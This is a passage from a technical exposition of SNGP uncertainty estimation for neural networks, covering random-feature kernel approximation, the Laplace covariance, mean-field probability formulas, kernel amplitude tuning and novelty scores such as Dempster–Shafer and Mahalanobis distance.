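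*A General Framework for User-Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes another remedy, which it credits to Wilson and colleagues. The method draws a random function from the prior with Fourier features, then corrects the draw using the exact kernel and the observations. This works because random features approximate the prior well. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) also describes them as highly accurate for sampling from the prior and says that variance starvation arises in the posterior. However, the correction requires solving a system with the $N \times N$ kernel matrix, which SNGP is designed to avoid.

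### The limit proof and its gap

The 2022 paper includes a proof that SNGP reaches the minimax solution far from the data. It assumes that the body preserves distances, and then considers an input whose distance from the training data goes to infinity:

1. The kernel value between the input and every training point tends to 0.
2. The mean logit is a weighted sum of those kernel values, so it also tends to 0.
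3. The variance tends to a constant.
4. Dividing a logit of 0 by any constant leaves 0, so the softmax gives every class the same probability.

All four steps hold for an exact RBF kernel. But the proposition defines the kernel as the inner product of random features, and the first step fails when the number of features is finite. Along a straight line through the hidden space, the approximate kernel is a finite sum of cosines with different frequencies. Such a function is almost periodic, meaning it keeps returning arbitrarily close to its earlier values, so it cannot converge to 0 unless it is 0 everywhere.

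The mean logit has the same form, and the long-run average of its square along almost any line is $\sigma^2\lVert\beta_k\rVert^2/D$. If the logit converged to 0, this average would be 0, which is true only if all the weights are 0. The prediction of a trained SNGP therefore does not converge to the uniform distribution.

Some directions are much worse than average. The Wide ResNet 28-10 that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR has 640 hidden features. With 512 random features, the matrix $W$ has 512 rows and 640 columns, so none of the cosines changes along a 128-dimensional space of directions. A hidden vector can move any distance in these directions and keep the same mean and variance. With 1,024 random features no such direction exists, but some directions still leave 639 of the cosines unchanged. The similarity to the starting point stays at around 0.62 however far a hidden vector moves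 along one of these.

A weaker guarantee still holds. The squared length of the feature vector is at most $2\sigma^2$, so no input can have a logit larger than $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\lVert\beta_k\rVert$, whereas the logits of a linear head are unbounded.

### How much the gap matters in practice

The approximation error from random Fourier features probably has little effect on predictions for most inputs far from the data. Suppose each of ten classes forms a tight cluster, where the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 0. With an amplitude of 1 and the smallest weights that produce these logits, the logits far from the data are typically about 0.3 in size rather than exactly 0. The highest of the ten probabilities is then about 15% on average, compared with 10% for a uniform prediction. With a linear head, it would be close to 100%.

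A distant point is extremely unlikely to look familiar by chance. For two distant points chosen without reference to $W$, the probability of a similarity above 0.5 is less than 2 in $10^{14}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. With 50,000 training points, the chance that any of them is this similar to a given distant input is still below one in a billion. This reasoning does not cover inputs designed to exploit $W$. It is also slightly idealised, because the body trains with $W$ in place and its hidden features are not strictly independent of it.

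The distance also can't become infinite for images, because bounded pixel values keep the hidden features bounded. SNGP's code can optionally normalise the hidden features before the GP layer, which limits the distances further.

In high dimensions, an unfamiliar input can be far from the training data even if it differs only slightly in each feature. With 640 hidden features and a length-scale of 2, two inputs that differ by 0.1 in every feature have an exact kernel value of 0.45. At a difference of 0.25 the value is 0.007, well below the approximation error, and at 0.5 it is about two in a billion. The approximate kernel cannot reliably distinguish a difference of 0.25 from one of 0.5. An exact GP could rank them in principle, though its variance would be within a fraction of a percent of its maximum in both cases. This loss of detail should rarely affect a decision to abstain. Variance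 starvation is a more serious concern because it can affect the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs at any distance.

### The number of features and the length-scale

Liu and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to the number of random features or the length-scale. They recommend 512 to 2,048 features and a length-scale of 2.0 for most tasks. For their 2022 experiments, they list 2,048 features for the language model BERT and 1,024 for the other networks. Going from 512 to 2,048 features halves the error in kernel values between distant inputs, from 0.044 to 0.022, but makes the covariance matrix sixteen times as large.

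Their explanation is that the body can adapt to the kernel during training. Doubling every hidden feature has the same effect as halving the length-scale, so gradient descent can partly compensate for a poorly chosen length-scale. In a classical GP the inputs are fixed, so a poor length-scale can ruin the fit. Spectral normalization limits this compensation by restricting how far the body can stretch its features.

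Liu and colleagues also tried orthogonal random features, which choose the vectors $w_j$ at right angles to one another to reduce the error in the kernel. They saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. The paper gives no figures, but the result fits the calculations above, in which the kernel error has only a small effect on predictions far from the data. The result is less informative about variance starvation, because orthogonal features make the kernel more accurate but 1,024 of them still provide only 1,024 directions. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an exact GP posterior would give better uncertainty estimates.

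## The Laplace posterior: computing the variance in one pass over the data

With random features, the only unknowns in the head are the $D$ output weights of each class. Training finds one value for each weight, but the variance of a logit depends on how far the weights could move without fitting the data noticeably worse. SNGP estimates this with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on their trained values. Its covariance comes from the curvature of the loss, and computing it takes one pass over the training data and one matrix inversion. However, the curvature depends on how confident the model is about its training examples, so when the training loss is close to zero, most of the difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can disappear.

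### From the curvature of the loss to a precision matrix

With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the head needs only one weight vector $\beta$. An example with features $\phi_i$ and label $y_i$ has the logit $z_i = \phi_i^\top\beta$ and the predicted probability $p_i = \sigma(z_i)$. Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision $s$, where precision is the inverse of variance. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

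$$J(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^N \left[\ln(1 + e^{z_i}) - y_i z_i\right] + \frac{s}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on large weights. The gradient is zero at the minimum $\hat\beta$, so close to that point

$$J(\beta) \approx J(\hat\beta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - \hat\beta)^\top H (\beta - \hat\beta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior density is proportional to $e^{-J}$, and with this quadratic in the exponent it is a Gaussian with mean $\hat\beta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.

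The first derivative of one example's loss with respect to its logit is $p_i - y_i$, and the second is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Since the logit is linear in $\beta$, each derivative with respect to $\beta$ contributes a factor of $\phi_i$. Adding the prior gives the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = sI + \sum_{i=1}^N p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here $s$ always stands for the prior precision, which avoids the ambiguity of the $\tau$ in the 2022 paper.

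In regression, every example adds its outer product $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ with the same weight. In classification, the weight is $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and falls towards 0 as the prediction approaches 0% or 100%. The label affects the weight only through the fitted prediction.

### Confident predictions add almost nothing

Suppose a model has a single feature that equals 1 for every example, a prior precision of 1 and 1,000 training examples. If the model predicts 50% for each example, the precision is $1 + 1{,}000 \times 0.25 = 251$ and the variance is about 0.004. If it predicts 99.9% for each, the precision is about 2 and the variance is about 0.5, which is about 125 times as large with the same amount of data.

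The data hardly constrain a logit once it is large, so this is not a defect of the approximation. Increasing a logit from 7 to 8, for example, lowers the loss of a correctly classified example by less than 0.001. But the variance therefore depends on how ambiguous the training examples are as well as on how far away they are. An ambiguous region with many examples gets a lower variance than an easy region with just as many.

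As a result, conflicting labels can, surprisingly, give a lower variance than labels that agree. In the classifier with one constant feature, the variance is 0.29 with five positive and five negative labels, and 0.42 with ten positive labels. In regression, whether the labels conflicted made no difference to the variance.

For confident and correct predictions, $p(1-p)$ is almost equal to the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$. The data's total contribution to the precision is therefore about as large as the summed training loss, and if a network drives this loss to zero, the data no longer reduce its variance. The table shows this effect for 5,000 training images (the number in each CIFAR-10 class), assuming they all have the same features and the kernel amplitude is 1. The ratio compares the variance far from the data with the variance at the training images.

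| Confidence on the training images | Sum of $p(1-p)$ | Ratio with $s = 1$ | Ratio with $s = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.5 | 51 | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.50 | 1.5 | 500 |
| 99.999% | 0.05 | 1.05 | 51 |

The variance here stays high everywhere, unlike in variance starvation, where it is low everywhere. Both problems shrink the difference in variance between novel inputs and those like the training data, which SNGP uses to detect novel inputs. A smaller prior precision restores much of this difference, and anything that keeps the training loss above zero, such as strong data augmentation, should also help.

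The default prior precision in software therefore matters. *Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP)*, a documentation page for AWS's open-source uncertainty library Fortuna, lists a default of 1 and warns that too large a value will dominate the data and make the covariance estimate meaningless. With a very confident network, 1 may already be too large.

The weights also have to be at the minimum of $J$ for the approximation to be valid. If all 1,000 labels in the constant-feature example are positive, the minimum is at a prediction of 99.5%. The Laplace variance there is 0.16, close to the 0.17 found by numerically integrating the exact posterior. Training without the penalty pushes the prediction higher, and at 99.9% the formula gives a variance of 0.5, three times the exact value. In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues set the penalty on the output weights to 0 but used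 a prior precision of 0.001 in the covariance matrix, so the mean and the variance came from different priors.

Both papers describe the Laplace approximation as asymptotically exact, based on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under suitable conditions, the posterior of a model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian as the data grow. This is limited reassurance for a confident network, because 1,000 examples predicted at 99.9% add only about as much precision as four at 50%. The result also applies to the random-feature model with a fixed network body, not to the exact GP.

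### The algorithms and their cost

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the random weights $W$ and offsets $b$ once and keep them fixed. Set $\Sigma^{-1} = sI$.
2. For each minibatch, update the output weights and all the hidden weights by gradient descent.
3. Apply spectral normalization to the hidden weights.
4. In the last epoch only, add $p_i(1-p_i)\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to $\Sigma^{-1}$ for every example in the batch.
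5. After the last batch, invert $\Sigma^{-1}$ to get $\Sigma$.

Steps 4 and 5 do not change the weights, so they do not affect the mean logits. For a test input, the model follows the steps in the first section, using this $\Sigma$ to compute the variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$.

| Operation | How often | Growth | Multiplications for $D = 1{,}024$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an example to the precision matrix | Once per training example | $D^2$ | About 1 million |
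| Invert the matrix | Once | $D^3$ | About 1 billion |
| Compute a mean logit | Per test input and class | $D$ | About 1,000 |
| Compute a variance | Per test input | $D^2$ | About 1 million |

For 50,000 training images, building and inverting the matrix takes roughly 54 billion multiplications. An exact GP would need on the order of 125 trillion, over 2,000 times as many. The computation needed to build the matrix grows linearly with the number of examples. The matrix takes up about 4 MB at four bytes per entry, regardless of the dataset's size.

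### Many classes and the shared matrix

With $K$ classes, the second derivative of the softmax loss is $p_k(1-p_k)$ for a single logit and $-p_j p_k$ for a pair of different logits. The full Hessian therefore consists of $K \times K$ blocks, each of size $D \times D$. Liu and colleagues derive this matrix and then simplify it in two stages. The first keeps only the diagonal blocks, which gives each class its own precision matrix with weights $p_{i,k}(1-p_{i,k})$. The second uses a single matrix for all classes:

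$$\Sigma^{-1} = sI + \sum_{i=1}^N p_i^*(1-p_i^*)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad p_i^* = \max_k p_{i,k}$$

The memory figures below again assume 1,024 features and four bytes per entry.

| Classes | Full Hessian | One matrix per class | One shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 420 MB | 42 MB | 4 MB |
| 100 | 42 GB | 420 MB | 4 MB |
| 1,000 | 4.2 TB | 4.2 GB | 4 MB |

The 2020 paper describes the version with one matrix per class. Liu and colleagues used the shared matrix in 2022 so the method would scale to tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet, which has 1,000.

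Dropping the off-diagonal blocks changes the variance. With two classes, one constant feature, a prior precision of 1 and 1,000 examples predicted at 50%, the full Hessian gives the difference between the two logits a variance of 0.004, while the separate blocks give 0.008. Only this difference affects the probabilities. With ten equally likely classes, the separate blocks overstate the variance of the difference between two logits by only 11%.

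Liu and colleagues call the shared covariance an upper bound on the class covariances. It is actually a lower bound. For any class $k$ other than the top one,

$$p^*(1-p^*) - p_k(1-p_k) = (p^* - p_k)(1 - p^* - p_k)$$

Neither factor on the right can be negative, since $p^*$ is the largest probability and two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Every example therefore adds at least as much to the shared precision matrix as to any single class's matrix. Inverting the matrices reverses the order, so the shared variance is never larger than a class's own variance. A Gaussian with a smaller covariance has lower entropy, so the paper's interpretation of the shared matrix as the maximum-entropy choice is also backwards.

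The error is probably mild for the predicted class. If a model gives one class 90% and divides the rest equally among nine others, the shared weight is 0.09, which is exactly right for the top class and about eight times too large for each of the others. Where the classes form well-separated clusters and the predictions are correct, the shared variance near a cluster is close to the variance of that cluster's own logit. Far from the data, all the matrices give the prior variance. An upper bound on the variance would use the smallest $p_k(1-p_k)$ for each example, but with 1,000 classes this would usually be so close to 0 that the data would hardly reduce the variance.

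### Exact sum or moving average

The exact method adds up the contributions of all examples in one epoch. The alternative is a moving average over minibatches:

$$\Sigma_t^{-1} = m\,\Sigma_{t-1}^{-1} + (1-m)\sum_{i \in \text{batch } t} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_0^{-1} = sI$$

In 2020, Liu and colleagues used a ridge factor $s$ of 0.001 and a discount factor $m$ of 0.999. In the 2022 paper, they used the exact sum for CIFAR and the bacterial DNA, and the moving average for larger tasks such as ImageNet. A moving average is convenient for an endless stream of data, which has no last epoch.

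The two methods estimate slightly different matrices. As printed, the moving-average formula converges to the sum for an average batch, although Liu and colleagues write that it converges to the prior term plus the sum over the whole dataset. The batch sum is smaller than the dataset sum by a factor equal to the number of batches, and the prior term shrinks by 0.1% at every step. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, or 5,000 batches of 256, so after one epoch the prior term is 0.7% of its initial value. Up to an overall constant, the result is similar to an exact sum with a prior precision of about 0.03. After ten epochs the prior term is effectively zero, and the inverse can become unstable in directions that the data do not cover.

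The missing constant makes the variances thousands of times larger in this example, but tuning the kernel amplitude can compensate for it. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that the best amplitude seems to depend on the estimator.

The moving average also weights recent batches more heavily. In the ImageNet example, the last 1,000 of the 5,000 batches account for about 63% of the data's contribution and the first 1,000 for about 1%. Random shuffling makes this harmless for common kinds of image, but a rare kind that appears only early in the epoch would have much less effect on the variance than it should.

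### What can go wrong in code

Accumulating the exact sum in every epoch without resetting the matrix counts each example once per epoch. AWS Fortuna includes a warning about this and a callback that resets the matrix at the start of each epoch. In the constant-feature example, 1,000 examples at 99.9% should give a variance of 0.5. If the sum continues for 250 epochs, the number that Liu and colleagues used for CIFAR, the variance falls to 0.004. The error would be larger in a real network, because its early predictions are less confident and therefore carry more weight. The matrix would also contain features from early in training that the trained body no longer produces.

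A milder version of this problem occurs within the last epoch, because the body keeps changing while the matrix accumulates. The first batches then contribute features from a slightly different network than the last ones. The strictly correct procedure is to freeze the body in the last epoch and update only the output weights. Liu and colleagues found that this made no significant difference to performance, probably because the features have already stabilised by then. They may not have stabilised if training stops early or the learning rate is still high. A separate pass over the data with all weights frozen avoids the issue but requires one extra forward pass per training example.

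The 2020 paper also describes an exact sum that starts from zero instead of $sI$. Without a prior term, the matrix has no inverse if the training features leave any direction uncovered. Tightly clustered features barely cover some directions, and the variance in those directions then depends largely on rounding error.

The 2020 paper also uses $m$ inconsistently. In the main text it is the small weight on the new batch, but in the appendix it is the large weight on the old matrix. Using 0.999 in the main-text formula would discard almost everything except the latest batch. The paper's table of settings gives the discount as 0.0999, apparently a misprint. With that value, the last batch would supply 90% of the matrix.

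### Compared with a Laplace posterior on an ordinary last layer

The same approximation works for a network with an ordinary linear head. After training, one more pass over the data gives the precision matrix, with the hidden features $h_i$ in place of $\phi_i$. The network needs no retraining, and its features cannot drift during the pass because the weights are fixed. SNGP's covariance could also be computed in a pass after training, but its cosine layer and spectral normalization must be built in before training.

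The two heads differ mainly in how the variance changes across the feature space. With linear features and no offset, the variance along any direction grows with the square of the distance from zero, as in the networks that Kristiadi and colleagues analysed. A hidden vector of zero therefore has no variance, even if no training example is near it. The logit there is also zero, so the predicted probability is still a sensible 50%, but the variance is useless as a novelty score. Cosine features have a nearly constant length, so an input gets a low variance only if its features resemble those of the training data.

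Gillis and Trappenberg rate last-layer Laplace as low for detecting out-of-domain inputs and medium for calibration, and SNGP as medium to high on both. They note that last-layer Laplace ignores uncertainty in the features and is overconfident without constraints on the body. Their ratings are qualitative and combine studies with different networks and datasets, and the SNGP rating is based mainly on the 2022 paper by its developers. SNGP also differs from last-layer Laplace in both the head and the body, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much of its advantage comes from the GP.

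## From logit mean and variance to class probabilities and novelty scores

After training, the GP head gives each input a mean logit $m_k$ for every class and one variance $v$ shared by all classes. SNGP turns these into probabilities by dividing the logits by a number that grows with the variance. The division roughly approximates an average over many possible sets of logits, and its strength depends on the kernel amplitude, which users tune on held-out data. An application that only needs to detect unfamiliar inputs can also use the variance directly or one of several other scores.

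### Averaging over the logits

Under the posterior, the logits are Gaussian variables rather than fixed numbers. Each possible set of logits has its own softmax probabilities, and the Bayesian prediction is their average:

$$p_k = \int \mathrm{softmax}_k(g)\; N(g;\, m,\, vI)\; dg$$

The covariance is $vI$ because SNGP's shared matrix treats the logits of different classes as independent, with equal variances.

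Averaging lowers the confidence because softmax flattens out as the probability approaches 1. With logits of (4, 0, 0), the first class has a probability of 0.965. Raising its logit to 8 increases the probability by less than 0.035, but lowering it to 0 reduces the probability by 0.63.

The integral has no closed form, even for two classes, where the integrand is a sigmoid times a Gaussian density. Taylor series are of little use because they converge very slowly for the sigmoid and softmax, as Daunizeau (2017) notes in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*. The sigmoid's series around zero does not converge for logits larger than $\pi$.

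One solution is to draw several sets of logits at random, apply softmax to each and average the results. This takes little compute because the network body runs only once per input. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time, needs a full pass for every sample.

With few samples, though, the average can look more confident than it should. Suppose that, for some input, each of ten classes has a mean logit of 0 and a very large variance. Each draw then puts nearly all the probability on one random class. The exact average is 10% for every class, but after ten draws the highest average is typically about 27%.

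Sampling also shows how much the predicted probability varies between draws, which the averaged probabilities alone do not. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a closed-form method offers only its own uncertainty measure unless someone also draws samples from it. For example, the two inputs from the worst-case discussion both had a confidence of 62%, but the probability varies between draws by about 2 percentage points for the familiar but ambiguous input (logit 0.50, variance 0.01) and by about 20 for the unfamiliar one (logit 0.59, variance 1).

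### Two classes and the factor π/8

For two classes, a well-known approximation replaces the sigmoid with $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This function has a similar S shape (statisticians call it the probit curve), and its average over a Gaussian does have a closed form. For a logit $z$ with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the derivation is as follows:

1. Replace $\sigma(z)$ with $\Phi(az)$. Both curves equal ½ at zero, where their slopes are $1/4$ and $a/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Equal slopes require $a = \sqrt{2\pi}/4$, so $a^2 = \pi/8$.
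2. $\Phi(az)$ is the probability that an independent standard Gaussian variable $\varepsilon$ is at most $az$. Its average over $z$ is therefore the probability that $\varepsilon - az \le 0$.
3. The variable $\varepsilon - az$ is Gaussian with mean $-am$ and variance $1 + a^2v$, so this probability is $\Phi\left(am/\sqrt{1 + a^2v}\right)$.
4. Use the approximation from step 1 in reverse to return to a sigmoid:

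$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)] \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

The two curves never differ by more than 0.018, so this part of the approximation is good. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, also list $3/\pi^2$ as a common choice for the constant. This choice matches the curves' variances, treating them as probability distributions, instead of their slopes at zero. The constant changes modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30.

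### More than two classes

The extension to $K$ classes starts by writing softmax in terms of sigmoids of pairwise differences:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_k(g) = \left(2 - K + \sum_{i \ne k} \frac{1}{\sigma(g_k - g_i)}\right)^{-1}$$

This is exact, because $1/\sigma(t) = 1 + e^{-t}$. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets out the three approximations that follow:

1. The mean-field step replaces each sigmoid with its own average. In general, the average of a nonlinear function is not the function of the averages, so this introduces an error.
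2. The other logits $g_i$ are replaced by their means, so only the variance of $g_k$ remains.
3. The two-class formula gives the average of each sigmoid.

With a shared variance, the result is the formula SNGP uses, where $\lambda$ is usually $\pi/8$:

$$p \approx \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda v}}\right)$$

Daunizeau had already published the main steps. Lu and colleagues applied them to uncertainty estimation and compared three versions. The simplest is the one above. The second keeps the variances of both logits in each pair, and the third also includes their covariance. When the logits are independent and share one variance, as in SNGP, the second and third versions both reduce to the simplest one with $v$ doubled.

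The table applies these formulas to mean logits of (4, 0, 0). The last column contains approximate values of the full integral, calculated for this example.

| Variance | Logits divided by | Confidence, SNGP formula | Confidence, both variances kept | Full integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
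| 100 | 6.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

SNGP's formula gives overconfident probabilities in every row except the first, because it ignores the variance of the competing logits. At a variance of 20, it gives 0.66, while the full integral gives about 0.59. Keeping both variances gives a closer value at the higher variances.

The mean-field error matters less than it appears from the table. Liu and colleagues found that sampling and the mean-field formula performed similarly, probably because tuning the amplitude can make up for most of a missing factor of two. With two classes, the mean-field error can also cancel the error from using separate covariance blocks. Near plentiful, ambiguous data, separate blocks double the variance of the difference between the two logits, and the mean-field formula halves it. With ten classes, little of the error cancels.

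Lu and colleagues tested the approximation indirectly, on an ordinary network with a Gaussian posterior over its last layer. They trained it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and measured how well its confidence separated digits from letters. The AUROC was 0.935 with 20 samples, 0.956 with 100 and 0.962 with 500, compared with 0.969 for the mean-field formula. They suggest that sampling needs many more draws to converge. The result supports the formula's practical use more than its numerical accuracy, because a higher AUROC doesn't show that the formula is closer to the integral. They also tuned the settings for this task by the AUROC on held-out data.

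### A temperature for each input

SNGP's formula works like temperature scaling, except that the temperature, $\sqrt{1 + \lambda v}$, differs between inputs. Dividing all the mean logits of one input by the same positive number keeps them in order, so the variance changes neither the predicted class nor the accuracy.

If each class had its own variance, the predicted class could change. For example, with mean logits of (1, 0.9, −5) and variances of (100, 0, 0), the simplest version in Lu and colleagues gives the first class 0.42 and the second 0.47, so the prediction switches to the second class. The values also no longer add up to 1, so Lu and colleagues rescale them.

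Unlike an ordinary temperature, the divisor is never less than 1, so it can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence. Lu and colleagues avoid this limit by tuning two constants, one that scales the covariance and one that acts as an ordinary temperature.

In their experiments, the mean-field formula had a lower expected calibration error than ordinary temperature scaling, at 0.015 versus 0.031 on CIFAR-100 and 0.009 versus 0.021 on ImageNet. The negative log-likelihood barely changed, falling from 0.92 to 0.91 on both datasets. The mean-field formula also has two tuned constants, while temperature scaling has one. On CIFAR-100, the versions that keep more of the variances had a higher calibration error, 0.022, so the better calibration cannot simply be due to a more accurate integral.

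### Tuning the kernel amplitude

Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on a small held-out set from the training distribution. They advise against using the training data because a large network overfits it, so the network's confidence on that data doesn't reliably predict its confidence on new inputs. Temperature scaling normally minimizes the same loss on the same kind of held-out data.

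The procedure is convenient because it needs no examples from outside the domain. The drawback is that we can use held-out data to tune the strength of the correction for familiar inputs, but the correction for unfamiliar inputs then depends on how much larger their variance is.

Suppose that familiar inputs all have about the same variance and need a temperature of 1.5. Logits of (4, 0, 0) then give a confidence of 0.88. If an unfamiliar input has the same logits but eleven times the variance, its temperature is 3.8 and its confidence is 0.59. If variance starvation has reduced the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar variance to 1.1, the confidence is 0.87, and tuning the amplitude on familiar inputs does not reveal the problem. If the network is already well calibrated on familiar inputs, tuning pushes the amplitude towards zero, and the variance stops affecting the probabilities for any input.

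The values that Liu and colleagues arrived at range from 0.001 to 30:

| Task | SNGP | SNGP ensemble | SNGP with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 30 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.5 | 5 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | – |
| CLINC | 0.1 | – | – |
| Bacterial DNA | 0.001 | – | – |

AugMix is a data augmentation method that combines several distortions of each training image. The best amplitude was lower with AugMix on both CIFAR datasets, perhaps because the network was already less overconfident.

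Kernel amplitude values can be hard to compare. According to Liu and colleagues, the best amplitude seems to depend on the type of data, the network, and the covariance estimator. They also write that the variance is proportional to $\sigma$, but their kernel has $\sigma^2$ in front, so it is unclear whether an amplitude of 20 multiplies the variance by 20 or by 400.

If the amplitude for bacterial DNA multiplies the variance and the prior precision is 1, as in the paper's printed formula for many classes, the variance is at most about 0.001 and the divisor about 1.0002. The probabilities are then nearly an ordinary softmax of the mean logits. With a prior precision of 0.001, the ridge factor in the paper's list of settings, the divisor could reach 1.18, which is still a weak correction. Any advantage of SNGP on this task therefore probably comes mainly from its mean logits.

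The software's default value of $\lambda$ is another constant to check. AWS Fortuna uses 1 instead of $\pi/8$, which is equivalent to multiplying every variance by about 2.5. At a variance of 20, this lowers the confidence in the example from 0.66 to 0.54. Users can change $\lambda$ after training, which has the same effect as rescaling the variance because only the product $\lambda v$ matters.

### Does the amplitude change which inputs look novel?

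Liu and colleagues report that the amplitude generally had no significant effect on out-of-domain detection. Their likely explanation is that multiplying every uncertainty by a constant does not change the ranking. That is correct for a ranking by variance, but their main experiments rank inputs by confidence, where the argument can fail. A two-class example shows this:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
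| Mean logit | 2 | 3 |
| Variance | 0.1 | 2 |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Confidence with ten times the variance | 0.84 | 0.73 |

A looks slightly more novel at first, but B looks much more novel after the change. The ranking follows the size of the logit, $|m|$, when the amplitude is very small and $|m|/\sqrt{v}$ when it is very large, so the variance affects the ranking much more at large amplitudes.

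The order of two inputs cannot change if the one with the smaller logit also has the larger variance. This is the usual pattern far from the data, where the mean shrinks towards zero as the variance rises, and it may be why Liu and colleagues saw little effect. Inputs with a large logit despite a high variance are more difficult because they risk being confidently misclassified. The amplitude determines how much their logits are discounted.

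Changing the amplitude can alter even the ranking by variance, unless the amplitude only multiplies the final variance. In the published algorithm, the amplitude is part of the random features, so it also scales the data's contribution to the precision matrix. This has the same effect on the variance as dividing the prior precision by $\sigma^2$, which can change the ranking.

For example, suppose the prior precision is 1 and there are two test inputs, P and Q. All of P's feature vector lies in a direction where the training data contribute a precision of 1 (before scaling by $\sigma^2$). Half of Q's squared length lies in a direction where the data contribute 100, and half in a direction with no data. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the variances are 0.09 for P and 0.05 for Q. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, they are 0.9 and 5.0. A larger amplitude gives more weight to the part of an input that the training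 data do not cover at all.

### Five novelty scores

A novelty score ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they seem and need not be a probability. In the table, a higher score means a more novel input. The Mahalanobis scores use the mean $\mu_k$ of each class's hidden features and a within-class covariance $S$ shared by all classes, both estimated from the training data.

| Score | Formula | Information used |
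|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $1 - \max_k p_k$ | Differences between mean logits, and the variance |
| Variance | $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$ | Position relative to the training data, but not the mean logits |
| Dempster–Shafer | $K / \left(K + \sum_k e^{g_k}\right)$ | Absolute size of the logits |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_k M_k$, where $M_k = (h-\mu_k)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$ | Hidden features only |
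| Relative Mahalanobis distance | $\min_k M_k - M_0$ | Hidden features, compared with one Gaussian for all classes |

Three inputs illustrate how the scores based on the head differ. The Dempster–Shafer values use the mean logits before the mean-field division.

| Input | Mean logits | Variance | 1 − maximum probability | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | (4, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
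| Familiar but ambiguous | (4, 4, 0) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.3, 0, 0) | 20 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

As in the earlier two-class example, maximum probability gives the ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs similar scores. This matters more for finding new classes than for finding likely errors. The variance and the Dempster–Shafer score, which is named after a mathematical theory of evidence, both separate the two inputs clearly.

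Liu and colleagues argue that the Dempster–Shafer score suits a distance-aware model because the size of its logits reflects how close an input is to the training data. As all the logits approach 0, the score approaches 0.5. With a linear head, the logits usually grow with distance, so the score would fall.

A weakness of the score is that it changes when the same number is added to every logit, even though the probabilities and the training loss stay the same. For example, shifting the logits (4, 4, 0) so that their mean is 0 increases the score from 0.03 to 0.28. Comparisons between inputs therefore depend partly on an offset shared by all the logits, which the cross-entropy loss does not control, although a penalty on the output weights does.

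Liu and colleagues compared every score in the table except the variance, even though the method is designed to produce one. Most of their detection results therefore test the variance only through its effect on confidence.

The Mahalanobis scores don't use the GP head, so they can be used with any network. The plain distance measures how far the hidden features are from the nearest class mean, in units of the usual spread within a class. The relative version subtracts $M_0$, the same kind of distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. This removes the influence of features that vary in the same way across all classes, such as the background of a photograph.

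Suppose there are two hidden features. The first separates two equally common classes, with class means of −3 and 3, and the second describes the background, with a mean of 0 in both classes. Each feature has a variance of 1 within a class, so the first has a variance of 10 over the whole dataset.

| Input | Hidden features | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a class | (3, 0) | 0 | −0.9 |
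| Same class, unusual background | (3, 4) | 16 | −0.9 |
| Halfway between the classes | (0, 0) | 9 | 9 |

The plain distance ranks the input with the unusual background as the most novel, whereas the relative distance is unaffected by the background and ranks the input between the classes highest. Liu and colleagues suggest that GP-based models retain more background features, which would explain why the plain distance worked badly with these models and the relative distance worked better. But the relative distance would still be −0.9 if the background feature were 100 instead of 4, so it can miss an input with extremely unusual features that are unrelated to the classes.

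## Spectral normalization: keeping distances through the network's body

Every novelty score in the previous section is computed from the hidden features $h(x)$, so none can detect a novel input after feature collapse. To prevent this collapse, SNGP uses spectral normalization, which caps the spectral norm of the weight matrices in the network's body. For networks with residual connections, a theorem shows that a cap below 1 keeps the features of different inputs apart. However, the image experiments used a cap of 6, and other conditions of the theorem also fail in practice, so the evidence for spectral normalization has to come from experiments.

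### The two-moons demonstration

Two moons is a toy dataset with two classes, each forming a crescent in the plane. Liu and colleagues used it to test SNGP's two components separately and together. A third cluster of points, absent from the training data, represents novel inputs.

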